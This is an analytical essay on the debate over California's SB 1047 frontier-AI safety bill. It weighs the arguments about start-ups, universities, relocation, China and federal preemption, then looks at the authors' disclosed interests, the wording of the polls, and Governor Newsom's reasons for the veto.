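Because the bill used a dollar threshold, falling prices would have taken newly trained models out of its reach, the opposite of what R Street warned. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a start-up with $60 million could afford 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the bill would not cover its model because the model cost less than $100 million. R Street's warning made more sense for fine-tuning, at least until the August amendments set a minimum cost for that too.

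Some start-ups are rich, however, and the threshold was based on the cost of the model, not the size of the company. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune. It would have had to spend more than 40 percent of that on computing power for a single model before the bill applied. A small laboratory that crossed the threshold would have had the same duties as Google, and Lemley's point about compliance applies well to it.

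None of these writers estimated the cost of compliance. If it were $5 million a year, it would equal 5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, a noticeable expense for a laboratory of fifty people but not for Google. California's 2025 law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare explains. This revenue threshold is a better way to spare start-ups than SB 1047's approach.

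### Universities

Li predicted that SB 1047 would "deal a death knell to academic AI". She based this mostly on the kill switch and the supply of open models. She also argued that academic models, which fell below the bill's threshold in 2024, would one day cross it if the country moved more of its AI investment from companies to universities, as she wanted.

The bill's final text valued computing power at average market prices, so donated or subsidized computing counted in full. That made it a little more likely that the bill would cover a laboratory with free time on a public cluster, which could have crossed the $100 million threshold without spending that much, or anything at all.

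On the other hand, many universities may have been exempt. In the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to be a "person", defined as an individual, one of various kinds of business, or "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". That wording suggests government bodies did not count. The University of California is public, so it was probably exempt, while Stanford, where Li teaches, is private and was covered. A court might still have treated a team of Berkeley researchers as individuals acting together.

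If Stanford had trained a model with $120 million of computing power, it would have had all of a developer's duties, with far fewer compliance staff than Google. Li was right that the bill made no allowance for this burden. But she gave no reason to think that a university's model of that size would be less useful to an attacker than a company's.

She could have asked for an exemption for research that stayed inside the laboratory. The bill required the full assessment before a university could use a covered model to design proteins, for example, even if nobody outside the university ever used the model.

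Her call for more public investment was compatible with the bill, which planned to place the CalCompute cluster at the University of California if possible.

### Would companies leave California?

Lekas warned that companies would weigh "near-impossible standards for compliance" against the value of doing business elsewhere, and that California could lose its advantage. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in a Merced Sun-Star op-ed, which Government Technology reprinted as *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*, that green cement projects he had invested in had moved from California to Utah because of regulation. He expected AI companies to move critical projects out of California too.

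Cement is a poor comparison because California regulates a cement plant for being in the state, and a plant that moves to Utah no longer falls under its rules. Last pointed out that SB 1047 applied to developers doing business in California "regardless of where they are headquartered". The final text supports him, since it has no test based on where a company has its headquarters or trains its models. A developer that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers would still have been subject to the bill.

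States can often regulate what companies sell within their borders, even if it was made elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. A company could still have challenged SB 1047 for regulating too much conduct outside California, and the outcome would have been uncertain.

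Khosla had a better argument when he predicted that California would be the last state to receive new AI tools. Companies sometimes withhold products from places whose laws they dislike, as Meta had done in Europe. But a company based in San Francisco could not have escaped SB 1047 just by refusing to serve Californians, because it would still have been doing business in the state. It would have had to both leave California and give up nearly 40 million potential customers.

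The bill might still have driven some companies away. A founder choosing between San Francisco and Austin may care less about one law than about what the legislature will do next. Last and Gandhi replied that nowhere else offered start-ups the same talent and money, and Last counted 32 Californian companies among the top 50 on a Forbes list of AI companies. This is a good reason to expect most companies to stay, though it is weak evidence of where new ones would start.

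In February, Ball was unsure whether the bill covered only Californian companies or every model distributed in the state. He thought companies could avoid a narrower law by moving ("hello, Austin!"), while a broader one would probably end America's leadership in AI.

Some opponents predicted both that companies would leave California and that the bill would damage the whole country. These predictions are in tension, because the wider a state's law reaches, the less a company gains by moving. The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, a later commentary on other California bills, acknowledged that reach when it argued that all American technology companies were in effect subject to California's laws unless federal law overrode them.

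### Would the largest companies gain?

Rules with fixed costs tend to favor big companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. Soon after the Senate's vote in May, Lauren Wagner, the founder of Radium Ventures, argued in The Information that SB 1047 would stifle innovation and could hamper competition. R Street argued that fear of liability could discourage the release of open models, so that new companies would have to license closed ones from Big Tech, resulting in "AI monopolies".

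Ball worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the agency that is supposed to supervise them. A high threshold meant the agency would deal only with very large corporations, which he thought were the most able to capture it.

The final bill partly addressed this by barring anyone with a financial interest in a company regulated by the Board of Frontier Models from sitting on the board. Its industry member would presumably have had to come from a company below the thresholds. Large developers could still have lobbied the board or lent it experts it could not otherwise afford.

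Bengio argued that the bill would "level the competitive playing field" by making every company pay for safety tests. Under voluntary commitments, a company that keeps its promises pays for tests that a careless rival can skip.

That helps careful companies against careless ones of the same size. The threshold put the largest developers at a slight disadvantage against small companies, which would not have had to pay for audits. The risk of entrenchment was greatest for a challenger about to cross the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million, a company planning a $105 million model could avoid that cost by spending $99 million instead, losing about 6 percent of its computing power. Compliance alone would therefore not have held many challengers back.

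Liability is a stronger reason to worry about entrenchment, because the bill did not cap damages. A $600 million award would hurt Google and bankrupt nearly any start-up, which might keep investors away. But a start-up can't lose more than it has, so it would have had less to fear from the largest awards.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is surprising if the bill was going to benefit the leading companies, as R Street expected. They may have thought they would lose more from liability than they would gain from weaker competition. Khosla thought the bill would benefit companies behind the leaders, and wrote that "commercial interests who are behind in the race" were encouraging the bill, though he named none of them. He and R Street cannot both be right about the bill's main effect.

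R Street's argument depended mostly on whether Meta and others would keep publishing open models. If they had stopped, the threshold would not have protected start-ups from higher prices.

### The race with China

Khosla thought advanced AI in China's hands was a much greater risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". A California law could slow American companies but not China. Lekas made a milder version of this argument, predicting that foreign developers not held to the same standards would gain ground.

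Khosla's argument depends on whether SB 1047 would have slowed American developers enough to matter, not on his point about sentience, which the bill didn't address. Bengio thought the bill's requirements were close to what the leading companies had already promised. If they kept those promises, the main additions would have been paperwork, an outside audit and the risk of being sued. A few weeks of extra work would hardly change a race between countries, but a ban on releasing one of the best models might, particularly if Chinese companies were only months behind. The bill would have banned the release of a model only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the United States would not want some of those models freely available to its rivals.

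The bill's spending threshold also limits the argument that it would slow innovation, because developers spending less than $100 million on a model would have carried on as before. Any slowdown would have come from a few companies with the money to hire more staff.

Khosla did not discuss the bill's rules against theft, which would have helped the United States compete with China. The bill would have required developers to protect covered models from "advanced persistent threats", the usual name for well-funded hackers who often work for governments. If a Chinese agency steals an American model's weights, China gets the results of the research without paying for it. The bill's main duties also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, which would have protected some military work.

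He quoted a more specific prediction by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Stoica warned that if Newsom signed the bill, the leading open-source AI used by Americans would come from "foreign nations". Newsom vetoed it, and the best open models come from China anyway. Stoica may still have been right that the bill would have made matters worse, but other causes must have been enough to produce the outcome he feared.

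Khosla became more conciliatory by the end of his op-ed. He called the bill's safety protocols "reasonable steps" and asked for narrower legislation and money for safety research through CalCompute.

### Should Congress have acted instead?

Almost everyone in the debate, including Bengio and the Los Angeles Times editorial board, said they would prefer federal rules. They disagreed about what California should do while Congress did nothing.

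Opponents had good reasons for wanting Congress to act first. Lekas argued that making frontier models safe required "massive resources that no state, even California, can muster". Khosla thought national security made AI a federal matter, and Rinehart, in *California’s High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness*, also wanted federal rules. Companies also feared a patchwork of state laws. Wagner counted 745 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in the first half of 2024, ten times as many as in all of 2023.

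SB 1047 partly addressed Lekas's objection about resources. Developers and auditors would have done most of the work, and any state guidance had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But if the federal government produced no guidance, California would have had to find the expertise itself.

The Los Angeles Times board wrote that Congress had proved "unable — or unwilling" to regulate big technology companies. Bills on data privacy and children's safety online had stalled for years, and California had passed its own laws. House Republicans had already said they would support no new regulation of AI. The board thought SB 1047 could push the federal government to set standards that might replace California's, and serve as a "backstop" until then. The bill provided for such a replacement by yielding to any federal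 law that overrode it, though Congress could have overridden it without that provision.

After the veto, the Financial Times editorial board also argued that it would be better if rules were "hashed out and enacted at a federal level", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024). The Center, which campaigned for AI safety laws, replied that Congress was making little progress in an election year and states could not wait. The Financial Times board still wanted lawmakers to "rework and clarify vague rules" rather than give up.

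Both boards thought AI needed rules and wanted Congress to write them. But the Los Angeles Times was willing to accept a flawed state law in the meantime because it did not expect Congress to act soon.

Omaar (2024), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, thought the Financial Times had missed the real problem, which was that legislators did not know enough about how harms from AI would develop, and that redrafting would not change this. If so, the objection applies to Congress as much as to California's legislature, and it supports first passing a law to collect the information.

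The case for relying on Washington has weakened since then. Khosla had praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Lekas had pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government then actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), a Justice Department task force targets California's laws, among others.

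Congress did eventually start writing rules. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan by Senate negotiators to override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. SB 1047 gave no agency the power to block models, so a company that opposed it in the hope of lighter federal rules could end up with stricter ones.

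These drafts partly support the Los Angeles Times's prediction about pressure, since both would replace state laws. But it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from California and how much from the models' rapid improvement. The board's pessimism about timing has proved more accurate. Two years after the veto, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and senators were still negotiating a draft.

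The patchwork of state laws has been less of a problem for frontier models than Wagner's figure of 745 bills suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) reports that New York and Illinois adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, and CSIS sees state bills converging on a requirement to publish safety plans. Companies can comply with several similar laws fairly cheaply. Most of the 745 bills were presumably about other uses of AI, where state laws can conflict more.

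### Which predictions can be checked?

Nobody can observe how many companies would have left California under SB 1047, or how much market share Google would have gained, but some of the other predictions can be tested without the bill. To check R Street's forecast about small companies, a researcher could list the developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model and count the small ones. The list would also show whether universities are near that threshold, as Li feared they might one day be.

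SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, which allows a weak test of the claim about relocation. If large developers had left California because of a law that mostly requires them to publish information, Lekas's warning about a much tougher one would look very plausible. If they stay, that is much weaker evidence against the warning, because they may accept SB 53 but would not have accepted SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions to get the newer law passed, and opponents had feared liability most.

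SB 53, the newer law, is even less useful for judging the burden on start-ups, since its main duties fall on companies with large revenues. It also provides no evidence of what a compulsory audit costs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the law for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance.

SB 53 can show what large developers spend on safety reports and whether anyone learns from them. Ziosi describes it as a way to gather evidence for later laws, similar to the evidence Omaar thought legislators lacked. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more skeptical. The law requires large developers to file quarterly summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk even if nothing has changed, and the foundation fears that these could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless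 the state analyzes them and shares its findings.

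## Who wrote the opinion pieces, and what readers were told

Nobody could test most of these predictions in 2024, and few newspaper readers would study the bill's text, so many had to judge an argument partly by who was making it. Publications gave readers plenty of titles and nicknames, but were less consistent about disclosing who had money or a political project at stake.

### The godmother and the godfathers

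Fortune called Li "The Godmother of AI" in the headline of her op-ed, and her author line described her as a computer scientist "widely credited" with that title. She is best known for ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. The "godfathers" of AI are Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Fortune's note about Bengio mentioned the award and compared it to a Nobel Prize.

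The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which campaigned against the bill, used the nickname the day after Li's op-ed. It published *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* and told readers that Li co-directed Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) also cited Lofgren's letter and a statement against the bill by faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at the University of California.

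Bengio and colleagues, who supported the bill, also cited their credentials, introducing themselves to Newsom as "senior artificial intelligence technical and policy researchers". Lofgren and Eshoo cited their experience as legislators. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Lofgren's committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus.

The "godfathers of AI" disagreed about the bill. Bengio and Hinton supported it, while LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked in June whether it would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) quoted LeCun's warning that without open-source AI, "AI start-ups will just die".

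The winners had shared the prize for the same work, so readers could not use it to decide which of them was right, and a two-to-one split is only a small majority. Their disagreement still made it hard to dismiss catastrophic risk as a fringe worry or to claim that the science was settled.

Much of the dispute was also outside these scientists' field. Research on neural networks helps someone judge how quickly models may improve, but it is little help in deciding whether a shutdown clause applies to downloaded copies or whether Meta would stop publishing its models. Li's op-ed was mostly about law and economics, as was much of Bengio's reply. A law professor such as Lessig was better qualified than any of the scientists to interpret the bill's text.

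### What the author notes disclosed

Neither Li's op-ed nor her author line mentioned her start-up, World Labs, or its backing by Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Lovely pointed out the omission nine days later. The author line also omitted her post at Stanford. The public record does not show whether Li or Fortune's editors decided what to leave out.

The bill was unlikely to cover World Labs, so Li's direct financial interest was modest. Her connection with the company's investor, Andreessen Horowitz, matters more. She wrote that the bill would harm "little tech", the phrase the firm was using to present itself as the defender of start-ups. Readers might have taken that claim differently from a founder the firm had invested in than from a university scientist.

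Lovely went further and accused Li of "parroting" the firm's talking points, but the evidence does not establish that. The AI Alliance had already made the argument about shutdown and open models in the spring, and Li could have taken it from the Alliance or thought of it herself.

Fortune disclosed more about Bengio's op-ed, stating after his biography that Wiener's office had facilitated the piece. That could have meant anything from an introduction to an editor to help with the drafting, but Fortune's readers could tell that the op-ed was connected with the campaign for the bill. Bengio also hoped for "additional key amendments", and Wiener made his largest concessions later that day. Given the involvement of Wiener's office, Bengio may well have known they were coming.

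The other writers' interests were easier to see:

- Ng's article in TIME listed his companies.
- Last was a co-founder of Notion, which stood to benefit from other companies' safety tests.
- Lekas worked for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Three weeks after his op-ed, SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) told Newsom that the bill would weaken national security and hurt California's economy. The letter claimed to represent thousands of companies.
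- Gandhi signed his open letter to the House Democrats as an officer of Encode Justice and told them that it co-sponsored the bill.

Hendrycks had the closest connection to the bill of any of these writers. He directed the Center for AI Safety, had helped write the bill, and was a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The American Prospect. Musk endorsed the bill a few days after they discussed it. Hendrycks had also held equity in an AI company, which critics called a conflict of interest. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, reports that Hendrycks gave the equity away and puts its value at about $20 million.

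### The money behind each side

Fortune (2024) reported in July that Wiener compared the fight between AI safety experts and some of the best-known venture capitalists to the one between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs of *West Side Story*. He said he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Each group accused the other of being a front for rich people.

Lovely made the case against the industry in three magazines. In The Nation, he described AI's "capitalists" as defending their material interests against civil society groups, workers and the public. After the veto, he argued in Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the industry mainly wanted to avoid liability. He said companies could not say this openly, so they made other arguments, often against versions of the bill that did not exist.

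His most detailed evidence is in The American Prospect, published on the day of the Assembly vote:

- **Campaign money.** Lovely went through the 20 largest career contributors to each of three members of Congress from Silicon Valley, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. AI companies and investors had given them more than $2.7 million in total, and software companies belonging to trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together this was nearly half of the money from those contributors. Google was the largest, with nearly $1 million.
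- **Family ties and shares.** Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Nancy Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at the end of 2023, and her husband bought about $2.4 million more of Nvidia in the summer of 2024.
- **Lobbyists.** Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended during the pandemic in breach of the state's own COVID rules. Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor. Both firms claimed to speak for small start-ups, and both had invested in OpenAI.

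The lobbyists are the strongest evidence, because the firms hired them to work on California legislation while the bill was pending. The campaign money is weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because they include donations from the companies' employees, many of whom live in or near these members' districts. The totals also cover whole careers, and Lofgren and Eshoo had each been in Congress for about thirty years, so some of the money came long before SB 1047.

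Pelosi had several possible motives for opposing the bill, and a list of them can't show which, if any, decided her position. She owned the shares, and she represented San Francisco, where many AI companies are based. KQED also reported that Wiener was expected to run for her seat when she retired. Astral Codex Ten repeats a rumor that she was trying to keep him from winning it so that her daughter could. She may also simply have thought it was a bad bill.

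Lovely's own reporting also shows that his picture of an industry defending itself is slightly oversimplified. Anthropic came close to endorsing the amended bill and Musk endorsed it, although it could have applied to Anthropic and to Musk's company. Lovely quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who wrote that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad".

Critics of the bill, in turn, charged that rich donors worried about human extinction had bought it. Many of these donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many people in the movement rank AI among the greatest dangers. From the New World, a newsletter, called the Center for AI Safety an "extremist organization" and named Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook,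 as donors behind the cause.

Organizations the two men funded did give the center money. But Bankman-Fried was in prison by the time the Senate voted, and Moskovitz had made his fortune at a company that opposed the bill. Neither had an obvious way to profit from it. Their interest was in seeing their beliefs become law, which can also distort judgment, and a group that raises money by warning of catastrophe has some incentive to keep finding catastrophic risks.

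Astral Codex Ten's account, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, partly confirms the charge. It says the bill owed "much of its specifics and support" to the three sponsors, and its author describes how his former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator after working out in the car what to say. But it also shows that the coalition was broader than From the New World suggests. CalCompute came from Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that the author jokes "isn't part of our conspiracy". The sponsors' role was also public.

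The same blog accused Newsom of vetoing the bill to repay a favor. Ron Conway, a technology investor, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The author admits to not fully understanding why Conway cared about the bill, so the connection between the donation and the veto is a guess.

### Why an interest is a reason to check

A writer's financial interest affects how much readers should trust the writer's opinion. Suppose a reader thinks a scientist of Li's standing would be 80 percent likely to oppose a harmful bill and 20 percent likely to oppose a harmless one. Her opposition then multiplies the odds that the bill is harmful by four. If the reader learns that a firm fighting the bill has invested in her company, he might raise the 20 percent to 40. Her opposition would then only double the odds, which makes it weaker evidence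 against the bill, but still evidence.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Learning that someone has a stake in a claim can reduce the weight of their testimony, even to nothing, but it does not normally make the opposite claim more likely.

A writer's motives hardly matter when readers can check the argument's premises. Lekas represented companies that disliked the bill, but his warning about criminal liability had some basis. Last had disclosed his job but still misdescribed the attorney general's powers. Li's claim about the kill switch was a possible reading of the bill, regardless of who had invested in her company, and Lovely was too quick to treat it as industry propaganda.

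A writer's motives matter more when readers have to take the writer's claims on trust. Li gave few reasons for predicting a "death knell" for academic AI, and Bengio gave few for calling the bill's demands "light". Readers who could not check these claims had good reason to want to know about Li's connection to Andreessen Horowitz and Bengio's to Wiener's office.

By the same reasoning, a claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Most of their employers opposed it or had avoided endorsing it, so the signers had something to lose. Musk's endorsement is harder to interpret. The bill could have imposed costs on xAI, but it would have imposed them on larger rivals too.

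### How Li's op-ed traveled

Li's op-ed appeared on 6 August, and the Chamber of Commerce was circulating it the next day. On 15 August, eight members of Congress cited it prominently in their letter to Newsom, according to Lovely's Jacobin article, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten.

Pelosi issued her statement a day later. She referred "interested parties" to Li, who she said was "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", and repeated her warning that the bill would have "significant unintended consequences". She also borrowed Li's phrase "moonshot mentality". The Voice of San Francisco quotes the passage at length, along with Wiener's reply.

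When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, he proposed a group of researchers to develop new guardrails. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Li would lead it. This time Fortune told readers about World Labs, but it still did not mention Andreessen Horowitz. By then Li's op-ed had been in circulation for nearly eight weeks, and Pelosi had presented her purely as a scholar. Lovely complained that the congressional statements had also left out Li's company.

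These citations of Li do not show whether she changed anyone's mind. Lofgren sent Wiener her own long letter of objections on 7 August, one day after the op-ed, so she is very unlikely to have based her view on it. Pelosi may have wanted a respected scientist to support a decision she had already made. Newsom had reasons besides the Fortune op-ed to choose Li, who ran a well-known institute at Stanford and had discussed AI policy with President Biden.

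Later events do not fit the idea that the industry had captured Li. She had ended her op-ed by offering to work with Wiener on better legislation. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) said that SB 53 built on the report Newsom had asked for, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill enacted the expert group's recommendations. These included making the largest companies publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents. But SB 53 does not impose liability for catastrophes, and Lovely thought such liability was what the industry most wanted to avoid.

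### What the polls asked

Both sides also claimed the support of ordinary voters, and had polls to prove it.

| Date (2024) | Commissioned by | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (pollster: David Binder Research) | Likely California voters | 77% for |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | 1,000 Californians | 59% for, 20% against |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% for, 25% against |
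| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce (pollster: Bold Decision) | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% for, 46% against |
| Late August | AIPI | California voters | 70% for |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action (pollster: YouGov) | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% for, 12% against |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% for, 25% against |

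Support ranged from 28 to 78 percent within a few months. Opinion did not swing that far. The pollsters were describing very different laws.

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording of the Chamber's poll. Before reading about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had only about 18 million jobs at the time. Respondents then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and would require "small startup companies" to pay possibly "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people expected companies to leave.

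The agency was in the bill until 15 August, and the size of the fines was about right for a company that had spent $100 million or more on a model. But few people would call such a company a small start-up, and nothing in the question mentioned safety tests or catastrophes. The Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". (A push poll is one meant to change people's opinions instead of measuring them.)

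The Chamber got the poll result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the question. Even after reading the question, more than half of respondents did not oppose the bill.

The sponsors' polls, by contrast, leaned in favor of the bill. The figure in the title of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) is the share of voters who wanted Newsom to sign. The question, in the group's *RV Omni 2024 September A* (2024), described companies testing their most powerful systems and adding "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. This summarized the bill's purpose fairly but included no argument against the bill and didn't mention what it might cost. The crosstabs show that 10 percent of respondents were unsure, remarkably few for a technical bill in another state.

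David Binder's question used almost the same words, so the one-point difference between the results is unsurprising. The *California Likely Voter Survey* reported that 55 percent of voters strongly supported the proposal. Brice cited the YouGov result when reporting the veto and correctly called the poll national, but did not mention that a sponsor of the bill had paid for it.

AIPI's questions were better because they included both sides' arguments. Respondents to its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) read about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then about red tape, companies leaving California and harm to open-source developers. Lovely quoted only the opening sentence of AIPI's late-August question, which made the question look more one-sided than a reader of the July version would expect.

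The institute was not neutral, however. It says it wants to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI's *New Poll* led with the 59 percent who supported the bill in July. In the full results, only 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38 percent were unsure.

In August the institute used its polling against Anthropic's proposed amendments. AIPI's *Poll* found that 69 percent of voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while 17 percent preferred to hold companies liable afterward. Supporters could reasonably cite this against the changes Wiener made ten days later. Support rose from 59 to 65 percent between the two polls, but the margin of error on that difference was about 7 points, too large to treat the rise as a trend.

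The September poll was an unusual attempt to settle the argument about wording. AIPI wrote the questions with Ball, who had opposed the bill since February. The first question began with the opponents' case, including the fear that the bill would concentrate power in a few companies by harming open-source AI, and then gave the supporters' case. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, voters still supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent.

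The lead shrank as respondents learned more. When the pollsters set out the arguments in more detail, 54 percent agreed with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When they named people and groups on each side, the figures were 48 and 33 percent. The named supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the Los Angeles Times, and the named opponents included Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

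The University of Southern California had no stake in the bill. Its poll, taken after the legislature passed SB 1047, found 56.9 percent of California voters in favor and 14.7 percent against. Together with the poll Ball helped to write, this is the best evidence that a majority of Californians supported the bill when given a fair description of it. The Chamber's result suggests that much of this support was weak and that a determined campaign could have reduced it.

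Voters' answers on whether California should act at all also depended on how the question was worded. The Chamber asked where AI policy was "best addressed", and 51 percent chose the federal government and 25 percent the state. AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, while 34 percent would still have left regulation to the federal government. The two results are compatible because a voter can prefer a federal law and still want a state one until Congress acts.

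## The veto and how commentators judged it

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he had three weeks to veto it or let it become law, but could not amend it. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to the campaign, though Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* pointed out that some of them dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe. AI company employees wrote to Newsom that the bill's requirements were "feasible and appropriate", as quoted in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Most of these appeals repeated the arguments of August, but Lin's op-ed in the Los Angeles Times made a new one.

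### Lin's case for signing an imperfect law

Lin accepted that the bill had defects and asked whether signing or vetoing it was more likely to lead to a good law. He thought a veto would let companies claim they had been right, while signing the bill would give them "considerable incentive" to help fix it in good faith.

Taken alone, this argument would justify signing almost any bad law, since companies have a stronger reason to fix a worse one. It works only if legislators can fix the law before its defects do much damage. SB 1047 largely met that condition. The Assembly committee estimated that no model in June 2024 had come near the computing threshold, so legislators would probably have had some time before the law applied to many companies.

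Good faith is harder to count on. A company that dislikes a law can help improve it, but it can also lobby to weaken it, challenge it in court or ask Congress to override it. Lin gave reasons to expect little cooperation, writing that most AI companies apart from Anthropic had opposed the bill instead of proposing changes. He concluded that they were against any mandatory regulation. That conclusion is too broad, because OpenAI had said it wanted federal rules, and Mozilla and Hugging Face had offered to help improve the bill.

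Lin also cited OpenAI as an example of why companies needed outside supervision. In November 2023, its board fired the chief executive because, in Lin's account, it thought he was leading the company down a dangerous path. Investors and others reversed the decision within days and pushed out the board members responsible, although OpenAI had designed the board to put the public interest ahead of profit.

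### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) conceded a good deal in his short message to the state Senate explaining the veto. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he wanted safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

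Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do and where people use it, while SB 1047 selected models by the computing power and cost of their training. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, or more so. A law limited to the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He added that rules needed to be based on evidence, and that this bill was not.

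Newsom asked whether the law should use a threshold of cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks". SB 1047 did both. Its threshold determined which developers had to test their models, and the tests were supposed to find the actual risks. Without some threshold, the same testing requirements would have applied to Google and to a student with a laptop.

His argument about adaptability was stronger. No state agency could have lowered the bill's $100 million cost threshold, so legislators would have had to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that had cost $20 million.

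Events soon strengthened this point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, described how developers had begun to improve models by using more computing power when running them, as well as when training them. SB 1047 counted only the computing power used in training. The report also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance.

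But the most worrying test results in the same report came from the largest American developers. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Size was still a fair guide to where dangerous abilities would first appear, but was less useful for predicting where they would be a year or two later, after other developers had learned to reproduce them cheaply.

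**High-risk settings.** Newsom complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A company would indeed have had the same duties whether its covered model answered customers' emails or helped run a power station. But a model's intended use reveals little about the risk of the harms in the bill, because a hacker can sign up for the same service as everyone else. The Center for AI Policy told the Financial Times that a model designed to translate documents could end up controlling the power grid. That example is a stretch, but a developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the settings in which people will use it.

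Newsom's warning that the bill could give the public a false sense of security is a prediction about how people would react, and he gave no evidence for it. The same objection applies to nearly every safety law that deals with only part of a problem, including the "over a dozen" AI bills on specific risks that he had signed in the previous month.

Newsom objected that "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems had not informed the bill. He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a study of how fast models were improving and in what directions. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This did not fully answer Newsom, because the researchers' involvement was not itself an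 analysis.

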